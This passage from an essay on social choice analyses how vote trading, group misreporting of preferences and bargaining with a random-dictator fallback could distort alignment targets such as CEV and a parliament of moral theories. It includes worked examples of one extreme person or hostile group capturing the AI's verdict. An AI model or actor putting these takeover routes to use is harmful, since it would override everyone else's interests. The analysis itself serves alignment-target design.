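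Other sequences of trades can cycle forever. A draft of *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) contains an example with seven voters and four proposals. Three voters like every proposal. Each of the other four gains 2 from one proposal and loses 1 from each of the rest. All four proposals initially pass, leaving those four voters with −1 each, so they trade votes and defeat all four. Two of them then reverse their part of the trade, which passes the two proposals they favour and gives them 1 each but leaves the other two with −2 each. The other two then do the same, so all four proposals pass again and the cycle can repeat.

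If every available trade has some chance of happening at each step, trading eventually reaches a stable allocation with probability 1. If voters trade only in pairs and never include ballots that make no difference, every sequence of trades reaches one. Idealised deliberators therefore need not trade endlessly, but the order of their trades can affect the verdicts.

### What a stable result can look like

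When any coalition can form, every stable outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If there were a better outcome for everyone, all the voters together could redistribute their ballots to reach it. The final stage of Riker and Brams's paradox is not stable once all three voters can deal together, because they would trade back to 2 each. Idealised deliberators might find it easier than real committees do to arrange deals that include everyone.

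Pareto optimal results can still be very unequal. Suppose that after their first trade, Ben and Cleo trade with each other again instead of with Ana, and defeat two more proposals, each of which would have given one of them −4 and the other 3. Casella and Macé point out that the resulting allocation is stable. Ben and Cleo have 5 each and Ana has −8, so the total has fallen from 6 to 2. The allocation is Pareto optimal because any change that helped Ana would hurt Ben or Cleo. The stable result in the X and Y example is also Pareto optimal, although it leaves Cleo worse off by 4 and lowers the total.

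Stable trading can also end at an outcome other than the Condorcet winner. Casella and Palfrey prove that if each voter starts with one ballot on each proposal, trading always reaches the Condorcet winner, if one exists, when there are three voters or two proposals. With three voters, any pair is a majority, and no majority prefers to replace a Condorcet winner. With two proposals, trading can reach only the sincere outcome and its exact opposite, and it ends at whichever the majority prefers. Neither reason applies when there are more than three voters and more than two proposals, as in an extrapolation procedure for all of humanity.

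Their 2018 draft shows how this can happen with five voters and three proposals, here labelled P, Q and R. Sincere voting passes all three, and that outcome is the Condorcet winner.

| Stage | Passes | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere votes | P, Q, R | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After 2 and 3 trade | R | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
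| After 4 and 5 trade | P, Q, R | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After 1 and 3 trade | P | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

The last allocation is stable even though voters 2, 4 and 5 would all prefer to pass everything, because they no longer hold the ballots needed to do so. Voter 2 began the trading to escape a loss of 2 and ends with a loss of 7.

### Traders who look ahead

Voter 2's mistake was to ignore what the others would do next. Idealised deliberators would presumably look further ahead, but in the July 2018 draft Casella and Palfrey found little support for the idea that farsighted trading produces better verdicts. In their farsighted version, members of a coalition compare the allocation they trade from with the one at the end of the whole chain of trades, and accept temporary losses if they prefer the final allocation.

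Farsighted trading can fail to reach any stable allocation, even where short-sighted trading would reach one. If a Condorcet winner exists, farsighted voters keep it only by not trading, because the Condorcet winner must be the sincere outcome and nobody joins a chain of trades that ends at the outcome where it began.

In one example with five voters and two proposals, both proposals pass under sincere voting. This outcome is the Condorcet winner, and no short-sighted coalition has a reason to trade votes, but farsighted voters can still abandon it.

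| Stage | Passes | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere votes | P, Q | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| After 4 and 5 trade | P | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| After 3, 4 and 5 give 4 all their ballots | Q | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Voter 4 helps to defeat a proposal they like in order to change voter 3's situation. At the start, voter 3 had an outcome worth 3 and would have refused one worth 2. Once Q has failed, voter 3 has only 1, so 2 is an improvement. Voter 4 ends up with a majority of the ballots on both proposals and decides both. Foresight has allowed two voters to make a third worse off and then gain that voter's cooperation by undoing part of the damage.

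The results on farsighted trading are less secure than the main theorems. Casella and Palfrey's October 2018 draft no longer contains the farsighted section. Casella and Macé repeat its conclusions in their review, but warn that they depend on how foresight is defined. The definition requires only that everyone who trades prefer the outcome at the end of the chain of trades. It doesn't account for whether someone else would divert the chain along the way, which a careful strategist would consider. Casella and Macé also think such foresight is improbable in real applications. This objection is weaker for idealised deliberators, who might have the time and knowledge to work through long chains of trades.

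### Vote trading in the laboratory

Ordinary people seem to recognise when no profitable trades remain, even if they don't reach that point in the way the theory predicts. In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) put 85 students into committees of five that voted on two or three proposals. Each student could see everyone's preferences and ballots, and what the result would be if the committee voted immediately. Students could offer to swap one ballot for another, and had to confirm the deal once they knew who had accepted. Trading lasted two minutes for two proposals and three minutes for three, with extra time after late deals. The computer then cast every ballot for the side its holder preferred, and students earned money based on the results.

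With two proposals, 76 per cent of the final allocations were stable, meaning that no pair of voters could make another profitable trade. With three proposals, 64 per cent were stable in both versions of the experiment. More than 80 per cent of all allocations were at most one trade from stability. The theory also predicted which kinds of voter would end up with more or fewer votes on each proposal, and average holdings moved in the predicted direction in all 29 cases.

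The individual trades fitted the theory much less well. Only 17 to 26 per cent gave both traders an immediate gain, compared with the 1 to 3 per cent expected from random trading. More than 40 per cent changed neither trader's payoff. Students often collected ballots on proposals they cared about even when the extra ballots made no difference, perhaps as a precaution against later trades. Fewer than one trade in ten left both traders better off at the end of the round than when they made it, so Casella and Palfrey rejected full farsightedness as an explanation for the students' behaviour.

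The sincere result was the most common outcome in every version of the experiment. This may be largely because of clumsy trading, since surplus ballots enlarged majorities and made later trades harder. Idealised deliberators who wasted fewer trades would probably reach the sincere result less often. They might also trade in large coalitions and talk beforehand, which the experiment didn't allow.

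### Does trading help the group?

Casella and Macé conclude that neither exchanging nor selling votes has benefits that hold across a wide range of conditions. They are more hopeful about schemes that let people shift their own votes between decisions without trading. Such schemes don't necessarily protect outsiders, though. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have two votes to distribute between proposals X and Y. If Ana puts both on X, Ben puts both on Y and Cleo casts one against each, both proposals pass by two votes to one, just as they would if Ana and Ben had traded.

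How often vote trading helps depends on how strongly people feel. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, modelled a committee, usually of 11 people, voting on two questions. Two members may swap votes without knowing each other's preferences, though everyone knows how preferences are distributed in the population. Jones calculated which trades people would offer when nobody could gain by changing their own strategy, and counted a trade as beneficial if it raised the committee's expected total welfare.

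When preferences were symmetric and most people were nearly indifferent, about 24.5 per cent of trades were beneficial, but none were when most people felt strongly. The share rose to about 95 per cent in a deliberately skewed case, where opponents cared intensely and supporters hardly at all. Jones also built a hypothetical committee from American voters' answers about government regulation and action on inequality. About 38.5 per cent of its trades were beneficial, so a typical trade would probably have done more harm than good.

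Jones's percentages don't transfer directly to idealised deliberators, who might know one another's preferences well. But they suggest that trading helps more if reflection leaves people with a few strong commitments and little interest in other matters than if it makes them passionate about everything. Even in Jones's skewed case, the gains shrank when he allowed every member to trade, because each trade was then less likely to affect the result.

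### Why a market for votes produces a dictator

Deliberators might also sell their votes. Simulated people may have no use for money, but future shares of computing power or territory could serve as a currency. An ordinary market, in which one price balances supply and demand, fails even with three voters. Suppose two people value one result at 12 and 10, and the third values the opposite result at 30. The third person needs only one extra vote to win. Once one opponent has sold, the other's vote is worthless, so its owner will sell at any positive price. No price balances supply and demand, because any price high enough to attract one seller attracts both, and a lower price attracts neither.

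Casella and colleagues found an equilibrium by letting people randomise between buying and selling, so that supply matches demand on average. Single votes are worth little in this equilibrium because only a majority guarantees the result. With 101 voters, the person who cares most tries to buy 50 votes, enough for a majority with their own. The person who cares second most randomises between selling their vote and trying to buy 50. Everyone else offers to sell. Whenever votes are traded, one person ends up with a majority and decides alone.

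A market for votes can raise expected welfare in a small committee if one member cares far more than everyone else, but in a large enough committee it does worse than simple majority voting. Casella and colleagues assume that each voter is equally likely to favour either side, but the market still does worse when one side is known to be the minority. According to Casella and Macé, Casella and Sébastien Turban found in 2014 that such a minority wins more often than the strength of its members' preferences justifies. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, whether it makes up 10 per cent of voters or 40.

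The dictatorship depends on the winner taking everything. Dimitrios Xefteris and Nicholas Ziros studied markets in which the outcome shifts in proportion to the votes on each side. When preferences were private and everyone faced the same odds, trading left every voter at least as well off in expectation. When preferences were known, the result could be worse than with no trading. A verdict on how to divide resources could be proportional to the votes, but a decision on whether to allow people to copy their own minds is harder to divide.

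### Voting on complete programmes

Deliberators can trade a vote on one question for a vote on another only if they vote on the questions separately. A designer could instead ask them to choose among complete programmes, each of which answers every question. Ana, Ben and Cleo would then choose among four programmes: neither proposal, X only, Y only, and both.

Voting on proposals as a single programme can prevent losses that sincere question-by-question voting causes even without vote trading. Suppose three people vote on three proposals, each of which gives two of them a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, with a different person losing each time. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, but everyone ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. If they voted on all three as a single programme, everyone would choose doing nothing instead. Casella and Macé credit Kadane with the general point that such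 proposals pass more easily one at a time than together. In Riker and Brams's example, everyone would likewise choose the programme that passes all six proposals over the one that passes none.

A Condorcet winner is also safer from vote trading if the procedure compares every pair of programmes and selects any that beats all the others. In the five-voter example, the programme that passes P, Q and R wins, and voters 2 and 3 have no separate ballots on P and Q to exchange. To defeat this programme, a majority would have to vote for another, and no majority prefers another.

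The safeguard is much weaker when no Condorcet winner exists. If the choice is between adopting both proposals and adopting neither, Ana and Ben vote for both without having to promise each other anything, because the programme already contains their deal. Suppose the group instead compares "neither", "both" and "X alone" in sequence, keeping the winner each time. "Both" beats "neither", "X alone" beats "both", and "neither" beats "X alone", so the last programme to enter always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose any of the three outcomes.

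Control over what goes into each package can do even more harm. Suppose a third proposal, Z, gives Cleo 3 and Ana and Ben −2 each. All three proposals together would leave everyone with −1, so everyone would vote against them as a single programme. Casella and Macé describe how Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia would get all three passed by splitting each proposal in half and pairing the halves. One bill contains half of X and half of Y, another contains the other half of X and half of Z, and the last contains the remaining halves of Y and Z. Each bill gives two people 0.5 and the third −2, so all three bills pass and everyone ends up with −1. Bundling is a safeguard only if each option is a complete programme and nobody can keep better programmes off the ballot.

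Thirty yes-or-no questions make more than a billion possible programmes, so comparing them all would be a large task. It would be easier with separable preferences, because the AI would only need to check whether any programme beat the sincere result. A solid majority would still win as easily as before.

The programme vote has an advantage for Cleo over an exchange of ballots, because Cleo can keep bargaining until the voting closes. Once Ana has given Ben her ballot on Y, Cleo cannot persuade her to help defeat it. But if Ana and Ben have only agreed to support the programme with both proposals, Cleo can still offer Ana a vote for the programme with X alone. That would give Ana 3 instead of 1 and reduce Cleo's loss from 4 to 2. Ben could then offer to support the programme with neither proposal, which would restart the cycle.

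## Misreported preferences by groups

When Ana voted for Y in return for Ben's vote on X, she misreported her preference in order to change the verdict. Deliberators can also misreport without exchanging anything. If several of them want the same result and a false ranking would produce it, they only have to agree on which false ranking to submit.

Under nearly every voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and voters may hold any strict ranking of them. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or for some combination of preferences a voter can get a result they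 like better by submitting a false ranking.

With only two options, majority rule is safe from misreporting, because voting against your favourite can only help the other option. Some rules are also safe if voters can hold only certain rankings. Suppose the options lie on a line, everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, and the rule picks the median favourite. A voter to the left of the median can move it only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which moves the result further from their real favourite. But the possible verdicts on dozens of separate questions can rarely be arranged on one line in this way.

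Asking deliberators for something other than a ranking does not prevent strategic reporting. Gibbard proved his result through a more general theorem about game forms, which specify rules and outcomes but not the players' preferences. That theorem also covers scores and essays, so a deliberator's best submission could still depend on what the others submit.

### What groups can do that individuals cannot

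The theorem guarantees that a single voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, but that voter's ballot may matter only in a near-tie. Groups have more opportunities. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) defines a group manipulation as a joint report that gives every member a result they prefer to the one they would get by telling the truth. Any individual manipulation is a group manipulation by a group of one, but Ana and Ben's trade shows that the reverse is false. When preferences are separable and a majority decides each question, nobody can gain by misreporting alone, yet Ana and Ben gain by misreporting together.

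Under the Borda count, a minority can defeat a majority by submitting a false ranking. Each deliberator ranks the options, and with three options a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose 60 deliberators rank A first, B second and C last, while 40 rank B first, A second and C last.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 160 | 140 | 0 | A |
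| The 40 rank A last | 120 | 140 | 40 | B |
| The 60 also rank B last | 120 | 80 | 100 | A |

If the 40 pretend that A is their last choice, B wins even though 60 per cent of the deliberators prefer A. No member could do this alone. A starts 20 points ahead and each false ranking takes one point from it, so at least 21 of the 40 have to take part.

The 60 can defend themselves by ranking B last, but this gives C 60 points. The 40 could then elect C by ranking it first, with 140 points to A's 120. They have no wish to, since they prefer A to C, but they could not have done so before the 60 misreported.

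With more rival groups, misreporting can produce the result that everybody ranks last. Suppose 99 deliberators form three blocs of 33 and rank four options, which receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. The first bloc ranks them A, B, C, D, the second B, C, A, D, and the third C, A, B, D. Sincere ballots leave A, B and C tied on 198 points, with none for D. If the first bloc alone moves D up to second place, A wins with 198 points against 165 each for B and C. The other blocs have the same reason to move D up. If all three do it, A, B and C get 132 points each and D wins with 198.

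### How much a group has to know

In the first Borda example, the 40 need to know roughly how the other 60 will vote. If the 60 had leaned towards C, the same false ranking might have elected C when a truthful one would have elected B.

Arribillaga and colleagues study what a coalition can do without knowing anything about outsiders' votes. Its members know one another's preferences and which results each joint report would leave possible. A manipulation is obvious if it rules out a result that every member considers worse than any result still possible, or if it makes possible a result that every member considers better than any result truthful reports could produce.

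Under some voting rules, an option always wins if more than half the voters rank it first. No coalition smaller than half the electorate has an obvious manipulation under such a rule. But whenever there are at least three voters and at least three options, some bare majority has one, except possibly with four voters and three options. Suppose the option with the most first places wins, and 51 of 101 deliberators dislike C, but 26 of them favour A and 25 favour B. If the 51 vote sincerely, the other 50 can elect C, but if all 51 rank A first, A is certain to win.

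Ignorance of others' preferences therefore protects a majority under these rules from minorities that misreport their own, but it does not protect a minority from a majority. A majority of idealised deliberators might lack that protection, because people who have spent a long time learning and arguing together would have a good idea of what the others want.

### How large a group has to be

In a large electorate, a group can be a tiny fraction of the whole and still have a good chance of being able to change the result by misreporting its preferences. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, analysed elections in which every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, along with many other ways of generating votes at random. For many common rules, the chance that a coalition of at most B voters can manipulate the result grows in proportion to B/√n and then levels off, where n is the number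 of voters. For 8 billion deliberators, √n is about 89,000. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* gives a similar estimate. With three options and random rankings, a coalition of 2√n voters is highly likely to be able to manipulate the result under Borda or a vote for one favourite. That would be about 179,000 people, or 0.002 per cent of humanity.

Random rankings make close results common, though, and close results are the easiest to overturn. Durand's model in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) allows for some agreement. Each voter adopts a common ranking with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Every rule Durand studied has a threshold for this probability. In a large electorate, some coalition, of any size, can almost always manipulate the result below the threshold and almost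 never above it. Durand's formulas give the thresholds for different numbers of options.

| Rule | 3 options | 10 options | 1,024 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff (repeatedly eliminate the option with the fewest first places) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximin (choose the option with the best worst head-to-head result) | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality (choose the option with the most first places) | 14% | 29% | 33% |
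| Borda | 25% | 73% | 99.7% |

Durand also tested the rules on rankings from Netflix ratings and political elections. The model predicted fairly well which rules would be more vulnerable. Coalitions could manipulate instant runoff in fewer than 12 per cent of cases in the Netflix data, whatever the number of options.

If extrapolation brings people's rankings closer together, as Yudkowsky hoped, it would make most rules safer from group misreports. Borda is still a poor choice for a verdict on many questions, because with the 1,024 packages that ten yes-or-no questions produce, the model's deliberators would have to agree almost completely before Borda became safe. But the model has only one common ranking, and a population split into two or three large camps, as in the Borda examples, could behave quite differently.

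### Misreports that improve the verdict

A misreport that changes the result may improve it. A set of 11 rankings from Durand can illustrate this. Five people rank the options B, A, C; four rank them A, C, B; and two rank them C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats B by 6 votes to 5 and C by 9 to 2. Under plurality, sincere voting elects B with five first places. If the two people who favour C name A instead, A wins by 6 to 5.

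Those two misreported their preferences, as the 40 did under Borda, but they moved the verdict to the Condorcet winner rather than away from it. The number of misreports is therefore a poor measure of how distorted a verdict is. Preventing all misreports under plurality would have made B win, even though six of the 11 people rank it last.

### Letting chance decide

Rules that use chance can remove an individual's reason to misreport. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules under which the ballots determine each option's probability of winning. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever raise their expected benefit by misreporting, however strongly they feel about each option.

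One rule that passes this test is random dictatorship, which draws one voter by lot and adopts that person's favourite. A ballot matters only if its voter is drawn, so voters do best by naming their real favourite. Another such rule draws two options by lot and holds a majority vote between them. It can easily choose something that everyone dislikes, since both options drawn may be bad. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, restate Gibbard's main conclusion that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that never choose an option when everyone prefers some other option.

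As Brandt and colleagues point out, random dictatorship cannot select a compromise. If voters have different favourites but share a second choice, that second choice has no chance of winning, even if it is the Condorcet winner. They also prove that with three or more voters and m ≥ 3 options, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance. With 1,024 packages, that limit is about 0.2 per cent.

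A group can gain by misreporting its preferences when the lottery would otherwise miss a compromise. Suppose there are only two deliberators, Ana and Ben. Each values their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a shared second choice at 0.8. If both name their favourites, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0, so each expects 0.5. If both name the second choice, each gets 0.8 for certain. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) describes the general problem for a closely related lottery. After the draw, nobody can do better without making someone else worse off, but before the draw there may be a different arrangement that everyone would prefer.

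| | Ben names his favourite | Ben names the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana names her favourite** | Ana 0.5, Ben 0.5 | Ana 0.9, Ben 0.4 |
| **Ana names the second choice** | Ana 0.4, Ben 0.9 | Ana 0.8, Ben 0.8 |

Ana and Ben each get 0.1 more by naming their own favourite, whatever the other does. This makes the rule strategyproof, but it also tempts both of them to break their agreement. Random dictatorship therefore stops group misreports only if deliberators cannot bind themselves to a deal. In this example, being unable to do so would leave each of them 0.3 worse off. Negotiators can also use the same lottery as a fallback if they fail to agree, but this creates other problems.

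A designer might settle for a weaker guarantee. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count a misreport as successful only if it would benefit anyone with the voter's ranking, however strongly they felt about each option. Some rules that prevent such misreports always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists. But this guarantee still allows misreports that benefit only some people with a given ranking. Idealised deliberators would presumably know how strongly they feel, and so whether a particular misreport would benefit them.

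### If the AI reads minds

One objection is that an extrapolation procedure may not need reports. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might work from "a complete readout of your brain-state" or an approximate model of the mind. If such an AI applied the Borda count to the first example, it would find that the 40 rank A second, whatever they claimed, and A would win.

The objection is correct for separate extrapolation, provided that the AI reads each conclusion accurately and the deliberators cannot influence what it finds. The 40 could not then lie about their preferences, but the rule would still give them a better result if their preferences changed and they really did rank A last.

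Misreports are also a problem again if the verdict depends on something the deliberators do. A designer who wants the result of a debate followed by a vote might have the AI predict the vote instead of holding it. If the deliberators would have voted strategically, an accurate prediction will include their false ballots. The AI could ignore the ballots and count the real preferences it finds, but then its verdict would not be the one the assembly would have reached.

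Christiano's design relies on a report too, since the AI's goal is whatever value function the virtual human would state. The virtual human has no reason to misreport, because his report alone decides the outcome, which makes him a dictator in the sense of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If he let his copies choose the value function by voting among three or more options, they would have the same opportunities to gain by misreporting as any other voters.

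### Hardening one's own values

People who cannot lie about their values might still change them. In the Borda example, suppose the 40 spend their years of reflection dwelling on everything wrong with A until they sincerely rank it last. B then wins by 140 to 120, and even a perfect reading of their minds would find no false report. They risk A winning anyway, which would leave them with an outcome they now detest instead of one they would have accepted.

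Yudkowsky's coherence rules would reward a similar effort, because they give more weight to strong, settled wishes than to muddled ones. A deliberator who knew this could avoid good counter-arguments, or seek out people who kept him angry. Even if nobody acted strategically, someone who sees merit on both sides might have less influence than a dogmatist.

One person changing their convictions would hardly matter among billions, so this is mainly a tactic for movements. A movement could also begin among real people, before any extrapolation. If its leaders learned that an AI would one day scan everyone and give more weight to firm convictions, they would have a reason to make their followers more zealous before the scan.

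CEV has some defence against this, because it leaves out wishes that people would reject on reflection, such as Fred's wish to kill Steve. But a zealot who hardened his values on purpose may be proud of it. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to ask whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition, and a person who cultivated a desire to win would answer yes.

The designers could scan everyone before announcing the rule, so that no movement had time to prepare. They could also hide from the deliberators how their conclusions would be used. But hiding this conflicts with the aim of finding out what people would want if they knew more, and it might fail if the deliberators worked out the purpose. It is unclear how many reflective people would deliberately distort their own values. The tactic needs many people willing to be less honest with themselves for a cause. That willingness is common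 in ordinary politics but might become rarer with long reflection.

### One person against billions

Some rules give extra weight to unusually shaped preferences, even if nobody has lied or changed their mind. Before an AI can add up people's benefits, it has to put their utilities on a common scale. One method, variance normalisation, rescales each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes how one person could take over an AI that used this method.

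In Cederborg's example, Bob gives maximum utility to one option, in which the AI builds a particular successor as soon as possible and gives it complete control, and minimum utility to every other option. Ordinary people have many options that are nearly the best and many that are nearly the worst, because small changes to a good world usually leave it good.

Suppose Bob values one of N options at 1 and the rest at 0. The standard deviation of his utilities is √(N − 1)/N, or about 1/√N when N is large. The AI divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which leaves a gap of about √N between Bob's option and the rest. Someone who values half the options at 1 and half at 0 has a standard deviation of 1/2, so their gap becomes 2. Bob can therefore outvote about √N/2 such people, even if they all consider his option terrible and agree on an alternative.

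| Number of options | Bob's gap after rescaling | Ordinary people he can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 17 billion | 8.6 billion |

Sixty-eight yes-or-no questions are enough to make about 3 × 10²⁰ packages. The calculation assumes the weakest possible opposition, because no other pattern of utilities gives a smaller gap between the best and worst packages after rescaling. But if ordinary people instead care separately and equally about every question, Bob needs only 75 questions to outvote 8 billion of them.

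Cederborg assumes that the AI knows everyone's utilities perfectly, so measuring preferences more accurately would not help. The example needs only one person like Bob among billions, though he is very strange and idealisation might make him less single-minded. A second person with a different obsession would not restore ordinary people's control, because they could only choose between the two obsessions. If the designers limited the AI to a list of 100 options, Bob would outvote only five people, but whoever wrote the list would have much of the power over the verdict.

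The rule also encourages others to become like Bob. If people reported their own utilities, everyone would have a reason to claim that only one package was worth anything. If they all did, every claim would have the same weight, and the package with the most supporters would win, as under plurality. Groups that agreed in advance on which package to name would beat those that did not.

A simpler scale, on which everyone's best option is worth 1 and their worst 0, would remove Bob's advantage, but people could still gain influence by adopting more extreme values. Suppose Ana values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. In a close contest between A and B, she adds only 0.1 to A's lead. If she came to regard B as worthless as C, she would add 1.

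## Bargaining when the fallback is a random dictator

Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale of utility across people, because each negotiator only has to compare an offer with what he would get if talks failed. But the fallback matters a great deal, since it determines which offers people will refuse. In one prominent proposal, delegates expect a random-dictator fallback, in which a lottery picks one of them to decide everything. This protects minorities from a solid majority, but it also gives power to the people everyone else has most reason to fear.

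### A parliament of moral theories

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) designed the procedure for one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. The person imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives egoism a 90 per cent probability and utilitarianism 10 per cent would mostly live selfishly. But the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on other issues to win the one they care about most, so the person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks.

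Bostrom added what he called an extra trick, in which the delegates act as if the vote were a lottery and an action with 30 per cent of the votes had a 30 per cent chance of winning. In fact, the parliament always takes the action with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this. Bostrom wanted to remove the 50 per cent threshold that gives a majority bloc absolute power, without leaving decisions to chance.

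*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory that favours pork pie, 30 per cent in one that favours linguine with clams, 10 per cent in one that favours lentil curry because it counts the welfare of all animals, and 20 per cent in one that only forbids pork. Most delegates strongly object to the pie and a few to the clams, but none strongly object to the curry. Since any dish with votes might win the lottery, delegates have a reason to bargain votes away from the dishes they object to. Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably win, even though few delegates rank it first.

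They distinguish their method from a random dictatorship because delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. Delegates fall back on a random dictatorship only if bargaining fails, in which case each would vote for their own favourite and expect a single random ballot to decide the result.

### From theories to people

In the Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky cited Bostrom's model when he argued that CEV need not be a majority vote. He thought animal-rights activists should not have to seize control of the procedure to protect animals, since most people would gain little from hurting animals. Cederborg uses the name "parliamentarian CEV" for the resulting design, in which delegates represent billions of extrapolated people.

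*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a similar design, in which an AI simulates a group of stakeholders with different values and follows the result of their negotiations and vote. It presents this simulated parliament as one of several tools and warns that using it would not guarantee that AIs benefit people.

### Why a narrow majority backs down

Under majority rule, Cederborg's 51 per cent could persecute the other 49 per cent to satisfy a faint preference, because they were certain to win. Suppose each member of the majority values a good future at 1, the same future with persecution at 1.01, and whatever the minority would choose alone at 0.5. If talks fail, the majority has a 51 per cent chance of 1.01 and a 49 per cent chance of 0.5, for an expected value of about 0.76. An agreement without persecution is worth 1, so the majority gives up the persecution and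 would concede a good deal more.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg accepts that a random-dictator fallback solves the problem of the barely interested majority. Even a large majority would have to negotiate with a small minority, and a larger minority could obtain more.

The protection depends on the delegates believing that a lottery will decide the outcome. If the 51 per cent learned that the AI would adopt the option with the most votes, they would have no reason to negotiate. Newberry and Ord stipulate that their delegates don't know this. That assumption is easy to make when the delegates are only a way of picturing moral theories, but harder when they are idealised deliberators, who are supposed to know more than real people do. A designer could instead program delegates to bargain as if the lottery were real, whatever they know, or could hold a real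 lottery, though every vote for a catastrophe would then make that catastrophe more likely.

### How hostility becomes bargaining power

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, objects that the same fallback rewards people who want to harm others. He imagines a small group of fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. If talks fail, the fanatics' delegates will vote for that punishment. The other delegates must treat these votes as carrying a real chance of the punishment happening, so they will make concessions to prevent those votes.

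The size of the payment is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the hostile group be a share p of the deliberators. The others all want the same future, which is worth 1 to them, and they value any part of it in proportion to its size. Having none of it is worth 0, and rule by the hostile group is worth −k. If talks fail, the others expect

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−k) = (1 − p) − pk.

If they give up a share x of the future, they keep 1 − x. They will accept any deal in which 1 − x is at least (1 − p) − pk, so the most they would give up is

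x = p(1 + k),

or the whole future if p(1 + k) is greater than 1.

Suppose hostile rule is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Against a hostile group of 0.1 per cent, the others' fallback is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, so they would give up about a tenth of the future. Against a group of 1 per cent, their fallback is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would give up everything.

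| Hostile share | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.011% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The column for k = 0 describes a group that would take the whole future for itself but is not hostile to others. Such a group can claim at most its share of the population. Hostility multiplies that maximum by 1 + k.

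When the fallback is a random dictator, considerate people do worse than greedy ones. Suppose animal-rights activists are 1 per cent of the deliberators, and their only demand is a ban on hurting animals that would take 0.5 per cent of the future's value from everyone else. If bargaining fails, the others face a 1 per cent chance of that loss, so they would give up at most 0.005 per cent to avoid it, and the activists don't get their ban. If the activists had wanted the whole future for themselves, the others would have given up as much as 1 per cent, which is more than the ban requires. Yudkowsky's activists can still succeed if the others disagree about something else, because the activists can then offer their votes on that question.

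Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament resists fanaticism because a theory cannot gain influence merely by treating more decisions as high-stakes. This is true of the theory's own stakes, but p(1 + k) depends on what is at stake for everyone else, not on how strongly the hostile group feels. Cederborg suggests that this causes little trouble among moral theories, because it would be surprising if a person gave credence to a theory that counted harm to other theories as good, but among billions of people, some will want others to suffer.

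### When the bargain itself includes harm

If deals can include harm, others can give up more than the whole future, and Cederborg's fanatics want harm. They would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. Suppose that 1 per cent are fanatics, a good future is worth 1 and the maximum punishment is worth −1,000. The others' fallback is then worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so their delegates would vote for a lesser punishment worth −9. Cederborg observes that the lesser punishment can be arbitrarily horrific, provided that the AI can think of something far worse.

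Fanatics can also divide their opponents. Cederborg describes a variant in which half the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare the potential converts if they vote for a settlement that punishes the other half. Each potential convert can escape the worst outcome only by joining the fanatics, so a small group of fanatics can form a winning coalition with people it had intended to punish.

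The danger depends on the fanatics being willing to accept something less than the harm they most want. Since the AI actually counts the votes, fanatics who rejected every compromise would lose by 99 votes to 1 if the others voted together.

### Changing the assumptions

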